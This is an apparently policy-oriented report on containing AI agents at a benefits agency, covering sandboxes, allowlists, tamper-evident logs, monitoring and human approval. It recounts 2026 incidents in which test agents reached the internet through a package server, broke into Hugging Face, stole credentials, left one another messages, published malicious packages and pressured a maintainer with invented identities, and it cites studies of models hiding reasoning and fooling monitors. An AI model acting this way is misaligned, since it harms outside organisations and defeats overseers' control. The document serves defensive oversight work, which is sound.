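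Credentials matter most when the network layer fails. If the program reaches the payment system without a key, that system should reject its requests. Kubernetes can automatically give programs a key to its own control system, and Podala Narasimha switches this off in every sandbox. Removing keys doesn't protect systems that don't require one, and it doesn't help if the agent finds a key itself, such as the administrator's password in the caseworker's old note.

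The last layer is a limit on the data the agency puts in the sandbox. If the sandbox holds only one claimant's spreadsheet, its contents can expose only that claimant's earnings, even if every other layer fails. The program can still do damage with data it is allowed to use. If a planted instruction makes it leave out December's earnings, the total will be wrong, and none of the six layers will detect the error.

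### Controlling the routes out

Agencies usually limit the agent's network access to an allowlist of permitted destinations and block everything else. A gateway checks each connection against the list and records it. Podala Narasimha lists outside services by name because their IP addresses change. Amazon's built-in network rules for Kubernetes can't filter by name, so an agency that uses them has to add other software.

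The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may gain access they shouldn't have if an allowlist is incomplete or out of date. For example, if the benefits agency changes suppliers but leaves the old supplier's server on the list, the agent can keep sending case files to a company that no longer has a contract.

An allowlist also restricts only the sandbox's direct connections. Suppose the agency lets its sandboxes download software from an internal server, which fetches it from the internet. The sandboxes have no internet connection, but they can reach a server that does. For every destination on the list, the agency should find out where it can connect and whether an agent can store anything there.

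The software deletes a single-use machine after it handles one case. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a reused one can carry material from one user to the next. The startup delay is negligible for 60 spreadsheets a day, but it matters in testing. If staff run 1,000 invented cases 20 times each and every machine takes 40 seconds to start, startup takes about 222 hours in total. Google's Kubernetes service shortens the wait to under a second by keeping machines ready.

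A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's entire state. Staff can restore it and rerun a case with one detail changed, such as removing a planted instruction. They should repeat each version several times, since an agent may act differently on identical runs. Restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left the machine. A snapshot also keeps whatever data the machine held, so an agency that takes snapshots of live sandboxes loses much of the privacy benefit of deleting those sandboxes.

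### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha combines these measures in a single design that assumes an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent's software runs in one area and can contact only the model and a gateway. It has a planner and a quarantined reader, much as in CaMeL. The gateway checks each tool call, including details such as how many copies of a program the agent wants to run. A separate area contains the tools, which hold the keys and carry out the calls. Programs that the agent writes run in sandboxes in another area, with no keys or outside connections. Kubernetes checks every change again, so someone with a stolen key could not avoid the rules by bypassing the gateway.

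In his main example, an online shop's checkout starts to fail. The reader summarises the logs, the planner proposes a restart, and the gateway holds the request until an engineer approves it. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs to shut the checkout down, it has to get past the separation between reader and planner, the gateway's rules and the final check by Kubernetes.

If each of these three barriers failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But if one administrator made the same mistake in the rules for both the gateway and Kubernetes, those two barriers would fail together, and the attack would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Podala Narasimha accepts that a design with so many sets of rules needs tests to check that they are consistent.

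He has not yet tested the design, but he proposes turning off the upper layers to see whether the lowest one stops the attack alone. An agency could run this experiment in its own test sandbox.

The choice of cloud supplier also affects how much of the work the agency must do itself. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers the most complete ready-made sandboxes, and Microsoft provides isolation based on virtual machines. Amazon had no managed equivalent when he wrote, so its customers had to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

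### Three failures of isolation in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real systems. All three were measuring the agents' hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents look for flaws in software and use them to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in separate containers with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. From 8 July, agents got online through that server and searched for the answers to the test.

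Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had blocked the direct route to the internet but not the indirect one. The isolation between runs failed too. Each run had its own container, but OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credentials for the package server, where agents could store material. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the server, which outlasted their containers, to leave one another messages.

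An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alert on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

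Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They happened in environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

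In one incident, the invented target had the same name as a real company's web address. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity.

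Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But after further analysis, it judged that the models had favoured evidence for that belief and pursued their task recklessly. It still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

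*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs with seven models, all inside virtual machines that AISI had deliberately left connected to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

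No agent escaped the virtual machines or tried to. AISI lacked fine-grained limits on where its agents could go online and had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

### Testing the isolation before each run

Trying to open a public website from inside the sandbox would have revealed Anthropic's problem in seconds. The same check would have missed OpenAI's problem because the direct connection was blocked. To find it, someone needed to attack the package server deliberately. At AISI, the check would only have confirmed that the agents had internet access, which staff already knew. The institute needed to reconsider whether the agents should have that access, and it admits that it didn't do so quickly enough as models improved.

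An agency should check the connections before every run, regularly test the sandbox by attacking it, and review each permitted route whenever the model changes. A single thorough test at the start is not enough because, as OpenAI notes, gaps often appear by accident, for example when several apparently unrelated changes combine over a few days or weeks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the keys should stay outside it. Before the evaluation, testers should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside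 a second sandbox.

Anthropic also asks testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false, and to confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means. OpenAI's experience supports the second request. The 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that its models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the shared server. A benefits agent could also face an impossible task, such as verifying wages from an employer that has closed, so it needs a way to hand the case to a person.

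These incidents are weak evidence of how an agent in a benefits office would behave. The developers and AISI had told the agents to attack something, and some of the runs that went wrong at Anthropic involved more than 30 hours of work. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its released products cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The agency can't apply the rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, to changes of address.

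All three accounts also come from the organisations responsible. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has worked with Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour in OpenAI's case, and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

The incidents are better evidence about sandboxes. A forgotten connection or a server with too many connections would leave a sandbox just as open in a government data centre, where the live sandbox holds real income data and the payment system may be on the same network. An agency is also unlikely to have as many specialists watching as OpenAI did, and OpenAI still took weeks to understand what it was seeing.

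### Stand-in systems and test data

A test sandbox needs imitations of the systems the agent will use in live service. At the benefits agency, the stand-in wage service should return data in the same format as the real one. It should also sometimes return a blank, reject a request or fail to respond, because an agent is most likely to guess or look for another way to get the data when this happens.

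Staff should give the stand-ins names and addresses that nobody uses outside the sandbox. Anthropic's invented company, which had a real company's name, shows the risk of reusing one. The keys to the stand-ins should also not work on the live systems, so that a test agent can't change a real payment if someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

The agency can fill these systems with real data, synthetic data about invented people, or masked data, which consists of real records in which software has replaced names, addresses and other identifying details.

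| Data | Privacy risk | What a good result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Very low if staff invent it; higher if software generates it from real records | The agent handles the situations that staff thought of | Oddities that nobody thought of |
| Masked | Moderate, because unusual households remain recognisable | The agent handles many of the patterns in real records | Details that the masking removed or distorted |
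| Real | Full | The agent handles cases like those it will meet in service | Rare cases and new kinds of attack |

Suppose one real case in 500 contains an oddity that no one at the agency would have invented, such as two claimants who share a bank account and a birthday. A thousand synthetic cases would contain none of these, while a thousand masked real cases would contain two on average, with about a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none.

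Masking can also create problems that real cases don't have. If the software changes a child's address in the household record but not in the school letter, the agent will see a contradiction and may report a move that never happened. Replacing each address consistently fixes this, but it also preserves the connections between people. A family with two sets of twins in a small town is easy to identify without its name. If the address of the women's refuge is masked, the records will still show that twelve families moved to the same place, and other details in their files could reveal where it is.

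Free text and scanned documents are harder still to mask, because a doctor's letter may identify the patient in ways that the software doesn't recognise. The agency should therefore protect masked data almost as strictly as real data. Synthetic claims are the right choice for attacks and for early tests in which staff expect the agent to misbehave. The agency can use masked records once the sandbox has withstood those tests, and leave real records for shadow mode.

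### A sandbox for the benefits agency

The benefits agency could build its two sandboxes as follows.

| Part | Test sandbox | Live sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The whole agent, working on one invented case | One program that the agent has written |
| Machine | New virtual machine for each case | New virtual machine for each spreadsheet, with a limit of five minutes |
| Network | Stand-in systems and the model | None |
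| Credentials | Keys that work only on the stand-ins | None |
| Data | Synthetic claims, later masked ones | One claimant's spreadsheet |
| Software | A fixed set that staff install in advance | The same fixed set |
| Output | Everything, for staff to study | Twelve monthly totals, as numbers |

In live service, the agent's own software runs outside the live sandbox, on a separate virtual machine for each case. That machine can contact only the gateway and the model. Neither sandbox can download software while it runs, so neither needs a package server like OpenAI's. If the agent needs a tool that staff haven't installed, it passes the case to a caseworker.

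Only twelve numbers can leave the live sandbox. That leaves little room for a planted instruction, but any of the numbers could still be wrong. The agency should treat them as untrusted data, and an official should approve any payment change that depends on them.

Before each program runs, a short check tries to contact ten places from inside the live sandbox, including a public website, the payment system and a neighbouring sandbox. With 60 spreadsheets, that makes 600 attempts a day. All of them should fail, and if any succeeds, the service should stop until staff have found the gap. Once a month, and after any change to the network or the model, staff should have a model try to escape from a copy of each sandbox.

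Suppose the agent then completes 1,000 invented cases without a mistake, and the gateway doesn't record a single forbidden connection. The agency would have good reason to move on to shadow mode, but several things would remain uncertain:

- The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three cases a day, even if real claims were no harder than the invented ones.
- The isolation might not hold against an agent that tried to get out, since this one apparently never did.
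- The agent might act differently if staff ran the same cases again. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.
- The agent might also behave differently in live service, because models sometimes change their behaviour during tests.
- The live sandbox might not match the plan. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test environment was offline.

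## Logging every command

When one of these controls fails, staff have to find out what the agent did. Suppose a claimant phones the benefits agency because her letters have stopped arriving, and a caseworker sees that the address on claim 4417 is wrong. An investigator needs to know whether the agent changed it and, if so, for whom, on what evidence, and why the policy decision point allowed it. The investigator should be able to find all this in the action log, without asking the agent.

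### What one entry contains

The Government of Canada wants departments to log the tools an agent uses, the actions it takes, the approvals people give and the key inputs and outputs. For each tool call, it asks for the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters (the details the agent passes to the tool). An investigator needs somewhat more, so the table shows a full entry for the change of address on claim 4417.

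| Field | Entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,418 | Whether an entry is missing |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 10:42:07 | What happened before and after |
| Agent and model | Claims agent 3; model version of 2 November; instructions version 14 | Whether the agent has changed since |
| Person served | Caseworker 208 | Whose rights applied |
| Task | Change of circumstances, claim 4417 | Whether the update was part of the job |
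| Tool | Household record: update | What kind of action the agent attempted |
| Parameters | Claim number; field "address"; new address (value in the claims database) | What the agent asked the tool to do |
| Data touched | Read: claimant's form, tenancy agreement. Changed: address, version 11 to version 12 | What evidence the agent had, and what to restore |
| Rule applied | Address corrections, version 9: allowed | Why the policy decision point let the call through |
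| Approval | None needed at this stage | Whether an official agreed |
| Result | Database confirmed the update, receipt 88213 | Whether the change took effect |

The investigator can use this entry to find the tenancy agreement, see who uploaded it, and restore version 11 of the address if the document is a forgery.

Rerunning the case is a poor substitute for a log, because the agent may act differently the second time. Participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this as a problem for investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

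The log should also include calls that the policy decision point refuses. If the agent tries to open a neighbour's claim and fails, nothing changes in the claims database, so the log entry may be the only trace of the attempt. According to National Law Review, the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October include preserving rejected tool calls to the extent an investigation requires.

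Binding rules on logs already cover AI agents and every other system at US federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, set out these rules in May in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. Agencies must be able to determine who performed an operation, which items they accessed, changed or destroyed, and what altered anyone's privileges. They must also synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. If the letter system's clock ran three minutes slow, the records could show a letter leaving before the change of address that misdirected it.

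At one kilobyte each, the benefits agency's 10,050 daily entries would take up about 10 megabytes. A full copy of the text that the model reads would take up about 660 megabytes a day if the 11,050 or so daily requests to the model averaged 60 kilobytes each. Most of that text would be repetition, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn makes it harder to find anything meaningful in the logs. The agency can avoid most of this repetition by storing each document once and referring to it in later entries.

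### Chaining the entries

Someone who wants to hide an action may alter the log afterwards. A hash function makes this detectable by turning a record of any length into a short fingerprint, which almost certainly changes if the record does. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and H is the hash function. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every record in the log.

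A toy hash function can demonstrate this. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits. The log below has three entries, each for a new weekly payment, and the chain starts from zero. For the second entry, 3 × 310 + 450 = 1,380, so the fingerprint is 380.

| Entry | Payment | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 540 |
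|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 2 | 450 | 380 | 470 |
| 3 | 275 | 415 | 685 |

Suppose an administrator changes the second payment in the log from 450 to 540 to cover up an overpayment to a friend. If he leaves the fingerprints alone, anyone who recalculates the second fingerprint will get 470 instead of 380. If he replaces 380 with 470, the third fingerprint will be wrong. He could recalculate every fingerprint up to the end of the log, which would make the altered chain consistent. But an auditor who had kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 415, would see that it doesn't match the new one, 685.

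The toy function is easy to cheat, since changing 450 to 1,450 doesn't change any fingerprint. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two different records with the same fingerprint.

The benefits agency also has to copy the latest fingerprint often and keep the copies out of the administrator's reach. If it sends the fingerprint to the national audit office every hour, he can rewrite at most an hour's entries, or about 1,256, without detection. A chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start or an action that was never logged. It also can't restore deleted records, so the agency needs a second copy of the log.

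Vought does not require chaining. He defines maturity levels for logging, and at the "Advanced" level an agency encrypts its logs and regularly hashes them. Hashing without a chain or an outside copy gives weaker protection, because someone who can replace a log file may be able to replace its hash too.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

In the six agencies' scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The insider doesn't need to trick the model, because deleting old logs is ordinary maintenance. Staff who later look for signs of an intruder will find the firewall's record of connections gone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

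If an agent cannot write to its log, another component must write the entries. At the benefits agency, the gateway in front of the tools should do this. It records the request and the decision before it forwards a call, and the result afterwards. If the log does not accept the first entry, the gateway should refuse the call. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the log and then act unrecorded. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to have shutdown policies for when their monitoring fails or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

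The agent should not be able to read the log either, because it could find other claimants' details there and learn which actions set off alarms.

Even a complete gateway log covers only calls that pass through the gateway. The database, letter system and payment system keep their own records, and these are better evidence of what happened than anything the agent reports. The agent may misread an error message as a success and tell a caseworker that it has corrected an address. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence.

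The benefits agency can compare the gateway's log with the claims database's records every night. Suppose the gateway logged 1,000 record updates, but the database recorded 1,003 under the agent's identity. Either the gateway failed to log three updates, or somebody made them by another route, perhaps with a stolen token. Staff could not find this discrepancy from the gateway's log alone, even if its entries were correctly chained. The comparison works only if the agent has its own identity.

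### Full logs and privacy

Official advice conflicts on how much to record, because a full log copies much of what the agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to monitor an agent's prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The Government of Canada wants departments to log the raw values of parameters only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. The Australian Government tells its agencies to document a model's reasoning without exposing personal or sensitive data.

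If the log contains everything, it will copy personal information from the records the agent opens. For example, when the agent opens the household record of a woman who has left a violent partner, her new address goes into the log with the tool's result, and may appear there again in the model's reasoning and the letter. Restricting access to the original record doesn't remove these copies. At 7,000 pieces of personal information a day, the agency would also collect 1.75 million in one place over 250 working days.

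But a log without values can hold too little information to investigate fraud. If a fraudster gets the agent to change a bank account and the log entry reads only "account number", the investigator can't see where the money went or that five other claims now pay into the same account.

The agency can solve part of this problem with a keyed fingerprint, which software calculates from the account number and a secret key. The same account number always gives the same fingerprint, so the investigator can link the claims without seeing the number. Without a secret key in the calculation, anyone with an ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and look for a match.

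A reasonable compromise is to split the log in two. The main part holds entries like the one for claim 4417, with references and keyed fingerprints in place of sensitive values. A sealed part holds encrypted prompts, documents and written reasoning, and staff open it only for a stated investigation. The chain should cover a fingerprint of each sealed item instead of the item itself, so that staff can delete the item when the law requires it without breaking the chain.

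This arrangement should satisfy Canada's advice if the department can justify each kind of sealed data on grounds of oversight or security. It still leaves a large store of personal information, which the agency may decide it doesn't need for low-risk cases. For example, the agency could keep the model's full text for all 50 daily payment changes but for only one in 20 of the other cases.

### Who may read the logs, and for how long

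Most people who use the log need only the main part. At the benefits agency, the agent's accountable owner could read that agent's entries, and a caseworker could read those for her own cases. Security staff need all the entries, because an attack may affect many claims. Opening a sealed item should require two people, one from outside the team that runs the agent, and the system should log the access.

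If a US civilian agency knows or suspects that someone has broken into its network, Vought requires it to give relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. At the highest of his maturity levels, staff get access to logs only when they need it, and disposing of old logs requires two separate approvals.

Vought requires agencies to keep logs for at least one year. Agencies must be able to search the logs immediately for the first six months, and may keep them in cheaper, slower storage for the rest. But his "Advanced" level requires only three months of immediate search. Agencies have until about mid-2027 to reach that level, so an agency could meet the deadline and still fall short of the six-month requirement.

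His rules replaced a 2021 memo that had required agencies to keep more data than most could manage. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 had missed the memo's August 2023 deadline. CISA warns that even collected logs may be useless in an incident if they arrive late, lack key details or survive only as summaries, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

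Recent incidents suggest that logs should be kept for at least a year. Organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, who notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents caused a breach there. An agency with 90-day logs would have had six days left to save the evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then the relevant entries in a 90-day log would have been deleted. A benefits agency may need to keep logs for longer than a year because it also has to answer appeals.

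### Public-records law

A log may also be a public record, in which case officials cannot delete it just because a security rule no longer requires them to keep it. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) addressed this in August in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which covers inputs, outputs and audit trails. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) explains that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on how an agency creates, keeps and uses it.

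According to NARA, likely records include audit trails that an agency captures and uses for official business, such as investigations. They also include outputs that an agency saves and uses officially, and saved prompts that staff circulate or use for more than personal convenience. If the benefits agency were American, its letter to a claimant would almost certainly be a record, and the log entry behind the letter might become one if an investigator relied on it. Nobody can tell in advance which entries an investigator will need, so the agency should agree a retention schedule for the whole log with its records officer before the agent starts work.

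Australian record-keeping rules differ by government. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* has federal agencies decide, based on risk, which outputs to keep, along with the associated prompts, inputs and sources. The Australian Government's addendum on agents is more specific and says agencies should capture whatever record keeping requires, including prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. The Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence and public records* says public authorities must manage records of prompts, responses, conversations and "all the processing steps", so they would have little room to discard an agent's intermediate steps.

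The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* also requires agencies to save AI-generated records in an official recordkeeping system, rather than leave them in the AI tool, and to protect them from unauthorised changes. An agency that relied on its model supplier's conversation history would therefore break the rules and could lose the records when the contract ended.

In the United Kingdom, the main statutes long predate AI agents but are broad enough to cover them. The Public Records Act 1958 applies to records in any medium, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to request recorded information that public authorities hold, subject to exemptions. Data protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The split log helps here too, because the agency can set different retention periods for the main entries and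 the sealed items.

### Turning logs into alarms

Nobody can read the log as fast as it grows, so software has to pick out what deserves attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using fixed rules or baselines of normal behaviour to trigger alerts or pauses.

A fixed rule sets off an alarm under a stated condition. The benefits agency could have one for any case that reaches its cap of 15 tool calls, and another for any change to the agent's own rights. Staff can easily understand and test such rules, but the rules catch only what someone has anticipated.

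A baseline is a statistical description of normal work, against which software compares new activity. The benefits agency's agent makes an average of 125 record updates an hour. If the updates arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 11, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 159. It would catch an attacker who used the agent to change hundreds of addresses in a morning, but not a thief who changed one a day. It would also go off every year when rents rose and thousands of claimants reported the change in the same week.

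Decoys, often called canaries, are false records or passwords that no legitimate task requires, so almost any use of them is suspicious. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest placing them where they would detect an agent that has gone beyond its intended limits, according to National Law Review. The benefits agency could put a fake administrator password in an old case note and set off an alarm if anyone tried to log in with it.

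Decoy claims need to be fairly numerous. If an agent opened 1,000 of a region's 40,000 claims at random, ten decoys would give about a 22% chance of catching it (1 − 0.975¹⁰), while 100 would give about 92%. Decoys will not catch an agent that misuses a claim it is supposed to open.

A second model can read the log for problems that are hard to define in advance, such as closing a claim over a missing form. It can also compare what the agent said it would do with what it did, another check the six agencies recommend. The second model can be manipulated too. If the agent copies a planted instruction into its output, the second model could follow it and report that all is well. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise operators to attack their own monitors in tests and to treat the text those monitors read as potentially hostile, according to National Law Review.

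CISA considers a model's conclusions from a log to be derived data, not an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security. Agencies should keep those conclusions linked to the authoritative record, and a person should review any action with serious legal, operational or privacy consequences. A summary such as "no unusual activity on claim 4417" should therefore never replace the log entries it describes.

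*SHADE-Arena*, a 2025 study by Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, measured how well models can detect harmful behavior by reading agents' transcripts. AI agents completed ordinary tasks while secretly attempting a harmful one, and other models rated how suspicious each transcript was. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, which means that given one harmful and one harmless transcript, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Newer models may be better at detection, but newer agents may also be better at hiding what they do.

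Even a much better reader would produce mostly false alarms, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of the benefits agency's bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If one case in 1,000 is bad, it will raise about 21 alarms a day, and only about one in 23 will be real. If there is one bad case every 20 working days, only about one alarm in 445 will be real. Staff who investigate hundreds of harmless cases for each real one will probably start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

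Evidence from live services is harder to find. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies. The benefits agency can do some measurement itself by adding invented bad cases to the log and counting how many its monitors catch. If they caught 45 out of 50, the estimated detection rate for cases of that kind would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%.

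An alarm is also useless if staff let the agent carry on regardless, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a step. It is tempting to use this text as a record, because a tool call alone doesn't show why the agent made it. The Australian Government suggests prompting models to "think step-by-step" so that agencies can capture the result. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also called for better recording of AI systems' reasoning. NIST may revise its general guidance on managing logs to cover evidence from AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

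But the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An agent at the benefits agency could likewise follow a planted sentence in a school letter and write a plausible explanation that never mentions it.

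Reasoning is more useful for raising alarms. In a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained the first model not to write about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. An agency should therefore ask its supplier whether training has penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning, and whether the agency will receive the full reasoning or only a summary.

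These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and newer ones may reveal more or less in their written reasoning. For now, it is safest to treat that reasoning as evidence that can expose a problem but cannot rule one out. If the agent writes that it will use a password it has found, staff should stop it and investigate. Even if its reasoning looks innocent, they still need to check the log and the receiving systems' records.

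The benefits agency should be especially careful when it explains a decision to a claimant, because the model's reasoning might attribute a lower payment to new wages even if a wrong household record caused it. The official who approves the reduction should base the explanation on the wage record and the rule that applied, both of which the claimant can challenge on appeal.

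## Human approval of high-impact actions

Approval is often the last chance to stop a mistaken payment reduction, so the official who approves one has to check that it is correct as well as explain it. But reviewers have limited time, and experiments suggest that they miss many errors. An agency therefore has to choose carefully which actions require human approval and what information the reviewers see.

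### Sorting the agency's actions

An agency can sort an agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do, how likely the agent is to make one, and whether staff could undo it. The likelihoods below are assumptions that the benefits agency would replace with its results from shadow mode.

| Action | Number a day | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
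| Read a record | 8,000 | None to the record, but the agent may later disclose it | Low, because the task determines which records it may open | Nobody can undo a disclosure | None; permissions and data labels apply |
| Update a record | 1,000 | Usually small, but large for bank details | Moderate, because the agent has to interpret documents | Yes, until a payment or letter relies on the new value | Only for bank details and fields that affect payments |
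| Send a letter | 1,000 | Small for an acknowledgement, large for a refusal | Moderate, because the agent may write free text | No, once it is in the post | For the 100 letters that aren't routine |
| Change a payment | 50 | Debt or eviction | Higher, because the wages, household and rules must all be right | Partly; the agency can pay arrears but can't reverse an eviction | Always |

An action that could cause severe or irreversible harm should need human approval even when an error is unlikely. Estimates of how likely an error is come from ordinary cases, and someone who plants an instruction in a document can make a rare error far more common. The Government of Canada's test for skipping review is whether an action has a demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse, regardless of how likely an error is.

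Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether staff can undo an action depends on the tool, not on who approved it. An official's approval doesn't make a posted letter easier to recall. They suggest "write staging", in which the agent writes to a pending layer and the official record changes only at a separate step. If the benefits agency holds all letters in a print queue until 5 pm, staff have until then to cancel a bad one.

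### Decisions that the law reserves to a person

Some decisions legally require human involvement or carry extra duties, regardless of how the agency classifies the agent's actions. The legal rules mostly cover decisions about people rather than tool calls, so the agency has to work out which calls put such a decision into effect. For example, updating a claimant's household status may end her entitlement even if the agent never uses the payment tool.

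Canada comes closest to reserving certain decisions for people. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives each system a level from I to IV according to how serious and lasting its effects are. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. If the benefits agency were Canadian and its payment reductions were rated Level III, the agent could not make them alone, however accurate it had been.

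The US rules require human oversight of high-impact AI but do not require a person to make each decision. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that systems for adjudicating federal benefits are high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

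In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. They are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, they are necessary for a contract, or a law authorises them with safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. Germany's general statute on administrative procedure, for example, permits fully automated decisions only where another law provides for them and officials have no discretion.

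Requiring an official's approval does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under that article if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agent whose recommendations officials almost always follow.

The EU's AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. After an amendment this year, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, the date Mohsenzadegan and colleagues used in their tests on EU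 and Austrian rules.

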